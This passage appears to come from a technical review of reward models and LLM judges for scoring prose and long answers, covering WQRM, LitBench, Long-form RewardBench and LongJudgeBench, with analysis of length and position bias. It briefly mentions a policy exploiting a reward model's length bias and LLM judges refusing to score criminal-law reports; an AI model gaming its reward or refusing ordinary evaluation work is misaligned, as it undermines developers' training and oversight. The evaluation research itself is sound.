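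During training, each answer gets up to three scores between 0 and 1. A language model marks each rubric item as met (1), partly met (0.5) or not met (0), and the rubric score is the weighted average. The same model gives a mark out of 10 for the answer as a whole, divided by 10 to make the global score. The code score is the share of the programmed checks that the answer passes. The reward combines them:

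reward = (rubric + code + α × global) / (2 + α)

If a program can't check anything in a prompt, the code score is left out and the 2 in the denominator becomes a 1. Suppose an answer fully meets a rubric item of weight 3, partly meets one of weight 2 and fails one of weight 1. Its rubric score is (3 + 1 + 0)/6 = 0.67. If it also passes one of two code checks and gets 8 out of 10 overall, its reward is 0.66 when α is 1. Weng and colleagues lowered α steadily from 1 to 0 over 800 training steps because they reasoned that the overall score is no longer useful for distinguishing answers once they are all decent. When α reaches 0, the same answer would get 0.58.

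Dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate small differences in score, so they trained with a variant of GRPO that instead multiplies each answer's difference from the group average by 6. In a trial run, this version improved faster and reached a higher peak.

To check the results, they compared a 7-billion-parameter policy's answers to 150 prompts before and after training. The prompts came from three benchmarks of writing and general requests. Four language models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3.5-397B) judged each pair of answers in both orders. Three people, recruited internally and without special expertise, judged the same pairs in random order, without knowing which answer was which.

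| | Trained policy better | Tie | Original policy better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of four language-model judges | 63.3% | 23.3% | 13.3% |
| Majority of three people | 50.7% | 40.7% | 8.7% |

Both groups clearly favoured the trained policy, as did every individual judge and rater. People called far more ties than the judges did. Excluding ties, people preferred the trained policy in 85% of pairs and the judges preferred it in 83%, so people were no less favourable to it when they saw a difference.

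People recorded more ties than the language model partly because of how Weng and colleagues counted. If the model preferred the trained policy in one order and called a tie in the other, they recorded a win. A person gave only one verdict per pair, so a second verdict could not turn a tie into a win. People may still have been more inclined to call ties, but this kind of procedure will tend to make a language model's win rate look more decisive than a human one.

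The agreement is also only between totals. Weng and colleagues don't report how often the judges and the people gave the same verdict on the same pair, and the totals are compatible with agreement on anywhere from 14% to 83% of the pairs. Two groups voting independently at these rates would agree on about 43%. The check therefore supports the claim that training helped on average, but it can't show that the judges could replace people on individual answers, as a reward has to. Weng and colleagues describe the check as small and diagnostic.

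It was also an easier test than the one GPT-4 failed in the PrefBERT study. The only comparison was between a policy and its own trained version, and training had raised the policy's average across five benchmarks from 32.3 to 39.8. GPT-4 made its mistake when it compared policies trained on different rewards. Weng and colleagues had such a pair, because they also trained the 7B policy on Skywork-Reward-V2, a conventional reward model. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, that policy scored 58.7 on WritingBench, and the policy trained on their own reward scored 59.3. The Skywork policy was much worse at following explicit instructions, which programs can check, so the two policies clearly differed in ways that were barely reflected in the writing scores. Human readers did not compare the two policies' writing, although the PrefBERT study found the largest disagreement between the judge and people where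 the judge's scores were nearly tied.

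## Reward models for prose, compared with expert writers and ordinary readers

WQRM and the LitBench reward models have both been tested directly against human readers of prose. WQRM was trained on edits that professional writers made to AI drafts, and the LitBench models were trained on votes on Reddit stories. Both beat the off-the-shelf LLM judges available at the time on their own benchmarks, but agreed with people less often on newly generated text. The WQRM study also measured how agreement changes with the gap between two scores, which helps in interpreting near ties like the one GPT-4 got wrong in the PrefBERT study.

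### How edits become scores and pairs

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, built WQRM (Writing Quality Reward Model) from LAMP, an earlier collection of 1,282 AI-written paragraphs, each edited by a trained writer. The paragraphs run from 150 to 400 words, and each has a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. One paragraph, about a narrator waiting in a car during a storm, rose from 3.3 to 7.0 after edits that included cutting a clause about the rain keeping time with the narrator's heart.

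Each edited paragraph gives WQRM a pair, with the edited version labelled as better than the draft, and a score for each version. WQRM is trained on each pair in both orders, so it can't learn to favour a position. The 1,000 paragraphs in the training set produce 2,000 pair examples and 2,000 scored examples.

Edits give a reward model clearer training data than ordinary comparisons do. When a labeller picks one of two unrelated answers, the model has to infer which of their many differences mattered. A LAMP draft and its edited version have the same content and differ only in about eight places that a writer changed on purpose.

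The best version of WQRM is a fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large, a bigger relative of the model used in PrefBERT. It scores single paragraphs much as PrefBERT does, but without a reference answer and on a scale from 1 to 10. For pairs, it compares its numerical representations of the two texts directly. Like PrefBERT's, its input doesn't include the request, so it can't penalize a polished paragraph that ignores the instructions. Chakrabarty and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a far larger model, but its best result was about four points worse.

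### WQRM against off-the-shelf judges

To compare WQRM with other judges, Chakrabarty and colleagues combined five datasets into the Writing Quality Benchmark, or WQ. It has 4,729 test items, many of which are the same pair in reverse order. GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models, judged the pairs without any examples to learn from:

| Test set | What each pair contains | Source of the label | WQRM | o3 | GPT-4o |
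|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Published author's paragraph, AI imitation | Author assumed better | 99.8% | 67.7% | 7.5% |
| Style Mimic | Published author's paragraph, writing student's imitation | Author assumed better | 67.3% | 67.5% | 47.7% |
| LAMP | Edited and unedited versions of an AI draft | Three professional writers | 72.6% | 41.4% | 37.8% |
| Art or Artifice | Short stories from the *New Yorker* and from AI | Three experts | 80.6% | 85.4% | 56.2% |
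| LM Arena | Two chatbots' creative writing | Chatbot users | 51.0% | 59.6% | 55.4% |
| Average | | | 74.3% | 64.3% | 40.9% |

Much of WQRM's ten-point lead over o3 comes from Synthetic Mirror. Nobody compared the texts in that set, and the benchmark automatically counts the published author's text as better. It does the same in Style Mimic. These two sets supply about half of the labels that the paper describes as expert.

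A model can get every Synthetic Mirror pair right by recognising AI text, without judging quality, even if it's fair to assume that Alice Munro writes better than GPT-4o imitating her. Pangram, a commercial AI detector, scored 100% on Synthetic Mirror, and its 65.0% on the whole benchmark was slightly ahead of o3. Without Synthetic Mirror, WQRM averages 67.9% and o3 63.5%.

LAMP is better evidence, because professional writers ranked those texts and most of the pairs contain no human writing. WQRM matched the writers' preferences on 72.6% of pairs. Both OpenAI models fell well below 50%, so they tended to pick the version that writers liked less. However, WQRM had trained on other paragraphs from the same collection, which gave it an advantage. On LM Arena, where ordinary chatbot users had voted, it did no better than chance.

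General-purpose reward models didn't solve the problem either. Skywork-Reward, which scores 93% on RewardBench, managed 60.5% on WQ.

A later experiment in the paper again raises the worry that WQRM is detecting AI writing. The model had been trained only on AI drafts and edits of them, so Chakrabarty and colleagues retrained it with 180 human-written paragraphs. They scored award-winning authors' paragraphs 10 and published students' paragraphs 7.5. The retrained model then gave other paragraphs by award-winning authors a median of 8.9, and writing students' imitations 8.6. Language models given the same detailed prompts as the students scored about 7 at best. The gap between human and AI writing was much larger than the gap between authors and students, even though the training labels put authors and students 2.5 points apart.

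### How experts ranked the texts WQRM selected

The more useful test is whether writers like what WQRM picks. Chakrabarty and colleagues had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B write 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. Fine-tuned copies of the two models then produced 20 edited versions of each draft by finding weak phrases and rewriting them in place.

WQRM scored the edits, and the group discarded any that scored below the original draft. Nine professional writers, recruited through creative-writing programmes, then ranked sets of three texts: the draft, a random remaining edit, and the highest-scoring edit. Three writers ranked each set.

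Writers gave the highest-scoring edit an average rank of 1.58, the random edit 2.09, and the draft 2.26. This means the highest-scoring edit won about 71% of its comparisons with the other two texts. It also came first in all three genres and for both models, with the clearest lead in fiction, which made up most of the training data.

The group discarded low-scoring edits, so WQRM never ranked a draft above an edit in this study. Any general preference for edited text would therefore count as agreement with WQRM. Such a preference can't explain much of the result, because random edits barely beat the drafts. Most of the edits' advantage came from using WQRM to select them.

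Length might explain some of it. In the one set of three that the paper prints in full, the draft has about 275 words and scores 3.30, while the top edit has about 175 words and scores 6.84. Writers who edit AI prose cut a lot of padding, and a reward model trained on their edits could learn to prefer short paragraphs in general. That would be the opposite of the bias that drove the GRM policy to its token limit, and a policy could exploit it just as easily. The paper doesn't report a test that holds length constant.

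### Agreement by size of gap

Over all pairs in the study, a writer agreed with WQRM 66% of the time. The figure was 72.2% when the two scores differed by more than one point. At the extremes the contrast is larger:

| Difference in WQRM score | An individual expert prefers the higher-scored text |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points or less | about 55% |
| More than 3.0 points | about 80% |

The reward model agreed with the majority of three writers more often than with individual writers. That agreement also rose with the difference in score. Chakrabarty and colleagues call this calibration, meaning that a bigger difference signals a more reliable verdict.

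Like any pairwise accuracy, the 66% average depends on the mixture of pairs. If half the pairs in a test set differed by less than half a point and half by more than three, WQRM's accuracy would be 67.5%. If nine-tenths of the pairs were close instead, the same model's accuracy would be 57.5%. Readers can estimate the average for a new set of texts from the agreement at each gap, which they can't recover from the average alone.

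This matters because training doesn't use the same mixture as a benchmark. The answers in a GRPO group are often similar in quality, and they should become more similar during training, as the summaries did in Stiennon and colleagues' work. On the LAMP test paragraphs, each writer's edit raised the median WQRM score by 0.2. A gap of half a point therefore equals the effect of two or three edits, which is a small difference between two separately written answers.

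GRPO then rescales the gaps. Here are two groups of four answers:

| WQRM scores | Top answer preferred to bottom answer | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0, 5.1, 5.2, 5.4 | about 55% | −1.18, −0.51, 0.17, 1.52 |
| 3.0, 4.0, 5.0, 7.0 | about 80% | −1.18, −0.51, 0.17, 1.52 |

The spread of scores differs tenfold between the two groups but the advantages are identical, so a ranking that is close to a guess changes the policy as much as one that four in five experts would agree with. Weng and colleagues' variant of GRPO would change the policy only a tenth as much for the group with the smaller spread. A developer could also treat scores within half a point of each other as tied.

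A verdict that is correct 55% of the time still has some value. Random errors partly cancel over thousands of prompts, though a consistent bias toward short paragraphs would add up. The risk is smaller with best-of-n, because choosing the wrong one of two candidates with nearly equal scores usually does little harm.

Low agreement at small gaps may also mean the paragraphs are equally good. The writers' agreement with each other at each gap would help to settle this, but the paper doesn't report it.

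The calibration figures also come from light optimisation. By the best-of-n formula, picking from 20 edits moves the text about 2.0 units of Kullback–Leibler divergence from its starting point, compared with 5.9 for picking from 1,000. The study did not train a policy against WQRM, and the 80% figure for a three-point lead might no longer hold after heavy training.

### How LitBench turns votes into labels

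*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses votes from a crowd of readers instead of judgments from a few expert writers. Its stories come from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post short fiction written to a prompt and readers vote on it. Each pair contains two stories for the same prompt, and the one with more upvotes counts as better. The training set has 43,827 pairs from before 2023. The test set has 2,480 later pairs, with stories averaging 550 words.

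Raw votes are a poor label, since a story can collect them for reasons unrelated to its quality. Fein and colleagues dealt with several of these:

- Small vote counts are mostly noise, so they kept only stories with at least 10 upvotes, and only pairs in which the lead was at least 25% of the winner's total. A story with 10 votes can lose to one with 14, but not to one with 13.
- Early stories have longer to collect votes. The winner in every pair is therefore the story posted later, which won despite its late start.
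- Readers' favourites were the longer story in 65% of pairs. Fein and colleagues sorted the pairs by difference in length and removed some until longer and shorter winners balanced out.

Training a small reward model on versions of the data with looser controls, the largest of which had over a million pairs, showed that more data didn't make up for worse labels. Without the control for posting time, the model's accuracy on the test set levelled off at 65%. Without the control for length, it reached 70%, but the model chose the longer story in most cases.

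Fein and colleagues list humour, social dynamics and an author's existing reputation as other influences on votes that the controls don't remove. Voters also don't need to have read both stories, so a LitBench "preference" isn't a comparison that any one reader made.

Still, a simple model that used only recognisable features of the stories correctly predicted the votes on 61.2% of held-out pairs, so the votes are not arbitrary. Witty dialogue and characters' inner thoughts counted in a story's favour, and long explanations of an invented world counted against it. Fein and colleagues also read 50 pairs themselves and found that many winners had a twist or a clever punchline.

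### What the LitBench models achieved

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best off-the-shelf judge, matching readers on 73.1% of test pairs. DeepSeek-R1 reached 71.0% and GPT-4.1 70.2%, while two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters scored below 60%. Fein and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and chose the best of several prompts for each model family. Some of those prompts asked the judge to predict which story would get more upvotes, so the scores may partly measure knowledge of Reddit.

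Reward models trained on LitBench did better despite being much smaller. A Bradley–Terry model based on Llama 8B reached 78% accuracy, as did a generative reward model, which reads both stories and answers "A" or "B". With 2,480 pairs, the margin of error is a little under two points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the lead over Claude. Training the generative model to write an explanation before answering, using GPT-4.1's explanations as examples, lowered its accuracy to 72%.

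People wrote all of those stories, but a reward model used in training has to rank stories written by a language model. Fein and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. The Llama-based reward model picked the best and worst story for each prompt, and 46 crowd workers in the United States and Britain said which of the two they preferred. Between 10 and 13 people judged each pair.

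People chose the reward model's favourite 56.4% of the time. This is weak support for the model, though Fein and colleagues present it as validation. The model's best and worst of 64 stories should be its easiest pair to judge, yet people agreed with it about as often as writers agreed with WQRM on its closest calls. The margin of error would be between four and five percentage points if every vote were independent, but it must be wider because the votes cover only 40 pairs.

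Part of the drop from 78% comes from a change in how agreement was counted. A LitBench label adds up many readers' votes, while the study counted each person's vote separately. If 56.4% of readers favoured the reward model's choice in every pair, a majority of 11 readers would favour it in about 67% of pairs. The remaining 11 points probably reflect the change from human stories to AI stories, which resemble each other more and are unlike anything in the training data. No off-the-shelf judge ranked the same stories, so the study can't show whether the trained model kept its advantage.

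### Expert preference and reader preference

Fein and colleagues also ran their best reward model on the WQ benchmark. It scored 50.2% on Synthetic Mirror, 47.8% on LAMP, 47.2% on Art or Artifice and 53.8% on LM Arena. It did well only on Style Mimic, where it scored 66.8%, almost the same as WQRM.

The model trained on LitBench predicts Reddit readers' preferences well, but it is useless for predicting how professional writers rank versions of an AI draft. WQRM predicts those rankings but not chatbot users' votes. Experts and readers may want different things, but the models' training data could also explain the results, since LitBench contains no AI text and WQRM learned from single paragraphs. Either way, the claim that a reward model for prose "agrees with people" is incomplete unless it specifies which people.

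*Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) compared one language model's ratings with both expert and crowd preferences, so differences between the two audiences are easier to interpret. The model's ratings of novelty predicted both groups' preferences. Its ratings of pragmaticality, roughly whether the wording makes sense in its context, predicted only the crowd's. But the model was worse at rating pragmaticality than novelty, so experts may care about pragmaticality in a way the model missed.

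Expert writers and ordinary readers both have gaps as a standard for judging reward models. The nine experts in the WQRM study had similar training, and writing students from similar programmes had produced the edits in the reward model's training data. Some of the experts' agreement with WQRM may therefore come from a shared preference for prose with few metaphors and little explanation. They also judged passages of only a few hundred words, so their judgements don't cover plot or pacing. But they read every text carefully, and Fein and colleagues cite research from 1982 in which expert readers of creative prose agreed closely with each other.

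Readers' votes cover whole stories and reflect a far wider range of taste than expert writers' judgments. But the votes come without reasons, and they depend on who was on the forum that day. LitBench also excludes stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, so a model trained on it gets few examples of the failures that a policy will produce early in training.

The choice between expert writers and ordinary readers depends on who will read the output. A company that sells light fiction to the public would learn more from readers, provided they are its own customers and are shown AI stories. For an editing tool aimed at professional writers, the WQRM approach makes more sense. Newer work doesn't always use both groups. *EnGRICH* (2026) tests its reward models on LitBench and the LM Arena part of WQ, which both use crowd labels.

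### Whether newer judges have closed the gap

There is little sign that newer judges do better on creative writing than the older judges in these two studies.

The most direct evidence uses pairs of texts from Ying, Li and colleagues' *Beyond Correctness* (2025). They removed AI-written texts with grammatical or factual errors, then had trained annotators score the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. They kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least a point. Fourteen LLM judges chose the text the annotators preferred 53.9% of the time on average. Two of the best were Doubao-1.5-Pro, with 68.7% in English and 62.5% in Chinese, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 65.7% and 62.7%.

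Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, gave a sample of the same pairs to newer models:

| Judge | Accuracy | Verdict changed with the order of the texts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 63.9% | 21.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% |

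The sample appears to contain 263 pairs, which gives a margin of error of about six points. None of the newer judges beat the best results from 2025.

Sensitivity to the order of the texts explains some of these scores. A judge that changes its verdict when the texts are swapped is right in exactly one of the two orders, so those pairs pull its accuracy towards 50%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the same verdict in both orders on only 38% of pairs, but it was right on about 72% of those. A developer could keep only the consistent verdicts and get fewer but more accurate labels. This wouldn't help with GPT-5.2, which was right on only about 55% of its consistent pairs, or with Kimi-K2.6, which rarely changed its verdict and was still often wrong.

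There is stronger evidence that specialised reward models have closed the gap. *Beyond Correctness* reports a score of 81.8% in English for RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a reward model that reasons in writing before it decides, and argues that the task needs such reasoning. But two similar models scored only 56.8% and 62.5%, and explanations made the LitBench model worse. The results in *Beyond Correctness* also need checking, because two unrelated reward models have the same English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

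Judges also still seem to favour machine-written stories. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) asked models to pick the preferred story out of four. GPT-4o was right 66.3% of the time, and a reward model trained on about 100,000 pairs of stories reached 75.0%. Existing models did markedly worse when the preferred story was by a human. WQRM scored 24.0%, slightly below chance, but the test suited it badly because it was trained on paragraphs rather than stories, and because four language models proposed most of the test's labels, which people then checked. Those labels may also have raised GPT-4o's score. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people scored the stories themselves. An LLM judge's scores differed significantly from theirs on all 11 dimensions of creativity, and the judge strongly favoured AI-written texts.

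Even a recent judge can favor one model when scoring stories and another when comparing them directly. In *POLARIS* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro gave Claude Opus 4.6's stories 83.0 on a rubric and GPT-5.4-mini's 74.9. When it compared the two models' stories directly, it chose Claude's only 9% of the time. Training one policy on the same judge's rubric scores and another on its pairwise verdicts could push the two policies in opposite directions.

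The best evidence for newer judges comes from *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), in which Gemini 3 Flash rated retold stories. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.44 with the median of three human raters, while a single rater's scores had a correlation of 0.40 with the median of the other two. The comparison slightly favors Gemini because a median of three ratings is less noisy than a median of two. Gemini may well be as good as one more rater on this task, but that is a low standard when the raters agree so little with each other.

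## Benchmarks for long outputs and where their labels come from

Human labels take longer to collect as outputs get longer. In *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026), people took about seven minutes to compare two answers that were only a few hundred words long. Two people judged each of the 7,323 comparisons, which comes to about 1,700 hours of work. A ten-page report would take far longer to read.

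Benchmarks for long outputs get their labels in different ways. Long-form RewardBench takes most of its labels from language-model judges. LongJudgeBench uses human labels and covers about 2,000 outputs. WEval deletes requirements from an instruction before a model answers it, so the answers should get worse in a known order. The meaning of a score depends on which method produced the labels.

### Judge-made labels in Long-form RewardBench

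*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on answers that average about 3,000 tokens. The prompts are Quora questions, questions to answer from retrieved documents, chat requests, writing tasks and mathematics problems. More than 15 language models wrote the answers.

Outside mathematics, two judges produced the labels:

1. GPT-4o wrote criteria for each prompt, with weights adding up to 10.
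2. GPT-4o scored each answer on the criteria, and the weighted scores gave the answer a total.
3. Huang and colleagues picked one answer at random as the preferred one, along with three answers that had scored lower.
4. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the preferred answer with each of the other three. The item stayed in the benchmark only if the preferred answer clearly won every time.

In mathematics, rules checked whether each solution was correct, and correct solutions counted as better than incorrect ones. These problems make up 458 of roughly 1,580 items, so judges labelled about 71% of the benchmark. The paper gives a total of 1,816, which doesn't match its counts for the five subsets. Gemini also filtered out unclear prompts. Huang and colleagues describe the labelling as automated and report no human check.

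### What the models scored

A model gets an item right only if it ranks the preferred answer above all three others. Mathematics items use pairs instead, because it was hard to find three wrong solutions for every correct one. Random guessing would score about 32% overall.

The best score was 74.9%, by Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B, a conventional reward model with only 3 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 scored 74.6% and Claude Opus 4 scored 74.4%. The Skywork model ranks first because it scored 87.5% on the Quora questions. A larger model from the same series scored 85.9% on them, but none of the other 20 models in the main results scored above 61.1%. Huang and colleagues don't explain this gap. On the other four subsets together, GPT-4.1 scored about four points higher than the Skywork model.

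Scores on the original RewardBench were much higher. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, for example, scored 95.1% on it and 72.7% on the long answers. Part of this drop comes from the change of format, because the original benchmark uses pairs of answers. On the four subsets with four answers per item, the model ranked the preferred answer first in about 74% of items. In each of the other items, it got one, two or all three of the comparisons with the preferred answer wrong, so its accuracy on individual pairs was between 74% and 91%.

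RewardBench 2 is a fairer comparison because its answers are short but most of its items also set one good answer against three bad ones. INF-ORM scored 76.5% on it. Across all 22 models, the average score is only 1.5 points lower on Long-form RewardBench than on RewardBench 2. This is hardly the "significant performance gap" that Huang and colleagues describe, though the two benchmarks differ in their prompts as well as in length.

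GPT-4o had the lowest score of the 22, at 60.9%, even though it had helped to label the set. On the four subsets it had labelled, its own criteria-based scores had ranked the preferred answer highest in every item. But when it chose directly among the four answers, without repeating the scoring procedure, it picked that answer only about 56% of the time. The labels therefore depend on the procedure as well as the model.

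GPT-4o did much better on mathematics, where its 73.1% beat 15 of the 16 conventional reward models, most of which scored around 70%. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 90.2%. Huang and colleagues attribute these results to the reasoning that these models can write out before they decide, which a model that only outputs a number can't do.

### Scoring mode and selection mode

Huang and colleagues tested general-purpose language models in two ways. In selection mode, the model receives all the answers together and picks the best. In scoring mode, it scores each answer separately, and the answer with the highest score counts as its pick.

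| Model | Selection | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74.6% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.6% | 40.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.2% | 36.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.0% | 29.2% |
| GPT-4o | 60.9% | 41.1% |

Scoring mode does worse mainly because of ties. Suppose a judge gives the preferred answer 8 out of 10 and the others 8, 7 and 6. The benchmark counts the whole item as an error, even though no answer scored higher than the preferred one. This happens often when the answers are long and competent and the scale is coarse. Conventional reward models output decimals, so their scores almost never tie.

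The low scores therefore don't show that these judges rank the answers badly. The ties would still be a problem in GRPO training.

Most of the language models fine-tuned as judges had learned to compare two answers, and they often failed to produce a usable verdict when the task changed. Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B gave an invalid response 68.8% of the time in selection mode and 73.9% in scoring mode, so its accuracy of about 25% is a poor measure of its judgement.

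### A single planted error

Huang and colleagues also ran a test in which they knew which answer was worse. They had Gemini 2.5 answer 100 non-mathematics prompts at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They then made two copies of each answer, adding a false or harmful statement to the first and a similar but correct or harmless statement in the same place in the second. A reward model passes if it scores the second copy higher.

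Each answer supplies one pair for every thousand tokens, with the error in a different position each time. The eight lengths give 36 pairs per prompt for each type of error, or 7,200 pairs across 100 prompts and two types of error.

The test compared one conventional reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, with GPT-4o. Answer length barely affected the Skywork model's accuracy, but the model was better at detecting errors near the end. GPT-4o did well on answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally worse on longer ones. It was also more likely to miss an error in the middle than one at the beginning or end, a pattern already known from work on long inputs.

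Huang and colleagues suggest that conventional reward models focus on the end of the text because their training pairs share a prompt at the start and differ only in the answer that follows. The architecture might also contribute, since these models usually compute the score at the last token. Either way, a policy trained with such a model would lose less reward for an error on page two than for the same error in the conclusion.

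The test used only one model of each type, so it can't establish that conventional reward models and language-model judges differ in this way generally. Huang and colleagues found some support for a general difference when they trained both types on 30,000 pairs, split into four groups by length. Only the generative models did better after training on longer texts. However, the labels for these pairs came from the same procedure as the benchmark's, so the result reflects how well each type learns to reproduce judge-made labels.

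### What agreement with judge-made labels shows

A high score on most of Long-form RewardBench means that a reward model agrees with GPT-4o's criteria-based scores in cases where Gemini also agrees with those scores. Chen and colleagues warn that such labels may make the benchmark circular and carry over its judges' biases.

Using two judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose each picks the answer people prefer in 70% of pairs. If their errors are independent, they agree on the right answer in 49% of pairs and on the wrong answer in 9%, so about 84% of the labels they agree on are right. If they make the same errors, only 70% of those labels are right. In the first case, a reward model that always matched people would score about 84% on the pairs where the judges agree, and one that reproduced the judges' mistakes would score higher.

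There is some evidence that no model can be relied on to catch another's mistakes. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) inserted misleading cues into judging tasks, such as a claim that most respondents had chosen a particular option. Accuracy on factual questions ranged from 50.5% to 97.0%, depending on the model and the cue, and no model reached 91% on every type of cue. The paper also found that the best model for checking a judge from another family depends on the bias. So although Gemini is probably a better check on GPT-4o than another OpenAI model, it can't replace a sample of human labels.

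Length is the most obvious candidate for a shared bias here. The preferred answers are longer on average in every subset:

| Subset | Source of the label | Preferred answers, mean tokens | Rejected answers, mean tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | Judges | 1,463 | 1,013 | +44% |
| Retrieved documents | Judges | 995 | 640 | +55% |
| Chat | Judges | 2,286 | 1,719 | +33% |
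| Writing | Judges | 2,779 | 2,090 | +33% |
| Mathematics | Rules | 6,182 | 5,878 | +5% |

Huang and colleagues reasonably reply that this isn't necessarily a bias, because detail matters in long answers and a longer answer often contains more useful information. Stronger models also wrote most of the preferred answers, and they may write more. But the length difference is far larger for labels that came from judges than for labels that came from rules. This could be because detail helps an explanation more than a proof, or because the judges liked length for its own sake, and the benchmark isn't enough to tell which.

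A simple check would be to score a rule that always picks the longest answer. Huang and colleagues don't report one, but Fan and colleagues do for their human-labelled answers. Each comparison has three possible results, because annotators could declare a tie:

| Method | Average accuracy on LFQA-E |
|---|---|
| People with doctorates | 79.9% |
| GPT-4o | 57.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 54.0% |
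| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 52.2% |
| Length alone | 47.7% |

On Fan and colleagues' benchmark, the two Skywork models do only five or six points better than measuring length. They score 68.2% and 69.9% on Long-form RewardBench, even though guessing is less likely to succeed there. Part of the difference arises because the Skywork models almost never predict ties and because Fan and colleagues deliberately chose answers of similar quality. Still, a reader who saw only the Long-form RewardBench scores would not expect these models to do so little better than measuring length.

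The creative-writing pairs in *Beyond Correctness* suggest the same thing. Conventional reward models agreed with the human annotators on an average of 52.7% of the pairs. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model agreed on 53.1% of the English pairs, whereas the Skywork model of that size tested on Long-form RewardBench picked the best of four answers 73.8% of the time on writing tasks. *Beyond Correctness* describes its pairs as matched for length, which would remove any benefit from preferring longer texts. But the matching must be loose, because in English the lengths of the preferred texts vary about three times as much as those of the rejected texts.

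### LongJudgeBench and its human labels

In June 2026, Chen and colleagues released LongJudgeBench, which tests language-model judges against people. Its outputs average about 9,250 tokens, three times the length of those in Long-form RewardBench. Most of the material comes from existing datasets, and they added 640 research reports of their own.

Depending on the dataset, the judge scores one output at a time, chooses between two, or ranks four. Chen and colleagues then convert scores and rankings into preferences between pairs of outputs so they can use accuracy throughout. The exception is a set of reasoning problems, where the judge only decides whether an answer is correct.

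They tested seven models, one of them with and without reasoning, which makes eight judges. Each judged the outputs with no help, with a rubric, with a reference such as an expert-written report, and with both. These are the averages over the eight judges:

| Material | Who supplied the labels | No help | Rubric | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 Chinese research reports | Three experts per report | 54.8% | 70.8% | 62.7% |
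| 640 Chinese and English research reports | Two annotators, plus a third if they differed widely | 41.8% | 47.9% | 42.1% |
| 164 scientific surveys, structure | Two experts | 54.5% | 61.8% | 60.9% |
| The same surveys, content | Two experts | 58.1% | 49.4% | 54.3% |
| 263 pairs of creative texts | Three annotators | 57.7% | 57.8% | n/a |
| 316 reasoning answers | At least two annotators | 54.9% | 54.7% | 81.7% |
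| 90 pairs of medical reviews, insight | Eight graduate students | 51.6% | 47.6% | 50.3% |

The best combination of judge and setting, Qwen3-Max with references, averaged 67.4%. The mean over all 32 combinations was 56.4%, not much above the 50% that Chen and colleagues take as chance. The judges included no Claude or Gemini models.

Nearly three-quarters of the benefit from references, apparently the most useful kind of help, comes from the reasoning dataset. There, the judge decides whether an answer matches the known solution, which the reference contains. Without that dataset, references raised accuracy by only about two points on average. A developer whose outputs have no answer key should expect a gain closer to two points.

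Rubrics helped most with the Chinese research reports, which experts had scored for comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. With a rubric, the judges' average accuracy was 70.8%, while agreement among the experts was 68.4%. The figures may not be strictly comparable, and the judges had an easier target because they were compared with the average of three experts. Still, the results suggest that a judge with the right criteria can do about as well as another expert on some long reports.

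The same kind of help lowered accuracy on the content of scientific surveys and on medical reviews. Judges given both a rubric and a reference did slightly worse overall than judges given only a reference. Chen and colleagues conclude that rubrics and references are useful but aren't always enough, and I'd add that a developer can't tell in advance which of them will help.

Judges' rankings of the group's own research reports correlated positively with the human rankings, even though their accuracy of 41.8% was lower than guessing would give. For one judge, Qwen3-32B without reasoning, Kendall's tau was 0.27 and accuracy was 39%. Without ties, a tau of 0.27 would mean an accuracy of about 64%, so the judge must have given many reports equal scores, which count as errors here as they do in Long-form RewardBench. Some judges also refused to score reports on criminal law, and Chen and colleagues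 counted each refusal as wrong.

Judging accuracy generally fell with length for the group's own reports, the surveys and the reasoning answers, but not for creative writing. For the Chinese reports, it was highest in the second-shortest quarter. The decline that Huang and colleagues found for GPT-4o may be specific to tasks where the judge has to find one flaw in a long text.

In more telling cases, a response's length hid the fact that it didn't answer the question. One user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecules is uncertain. The response ran to about 12,000 tokens and covered software syntax and other general topics, but spent only a few sentences on orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87. The extra information was of little use to this user, although Huang and colleagues offer such information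 as a reason to prefer longer answers.

The human labels also have limits. For the 640 research reports, annotators scored structure, presentation and bias, and they didn't have to check facts exhaustively. The reports average 10,000 tokens, and the annotation cost about $2,260 in total, or less than $2 per reading, so many of the readings were probably quick. Annotators agreed well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.76 for their averaged scores, but people can agree about a report's structure without reading it closely.

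### WEval and labels from deleted requirements

*From Coarse to Fine* (Ren, Pan and colleagues, April 2026) presents WEval, a benchmark that needs neither language-model judges nor human raters to rank the answers. It starts from 550 writing prompts, each with five added requirements, such as a set number of paragraphs, two metaphors, a specific format or a topic to cover.

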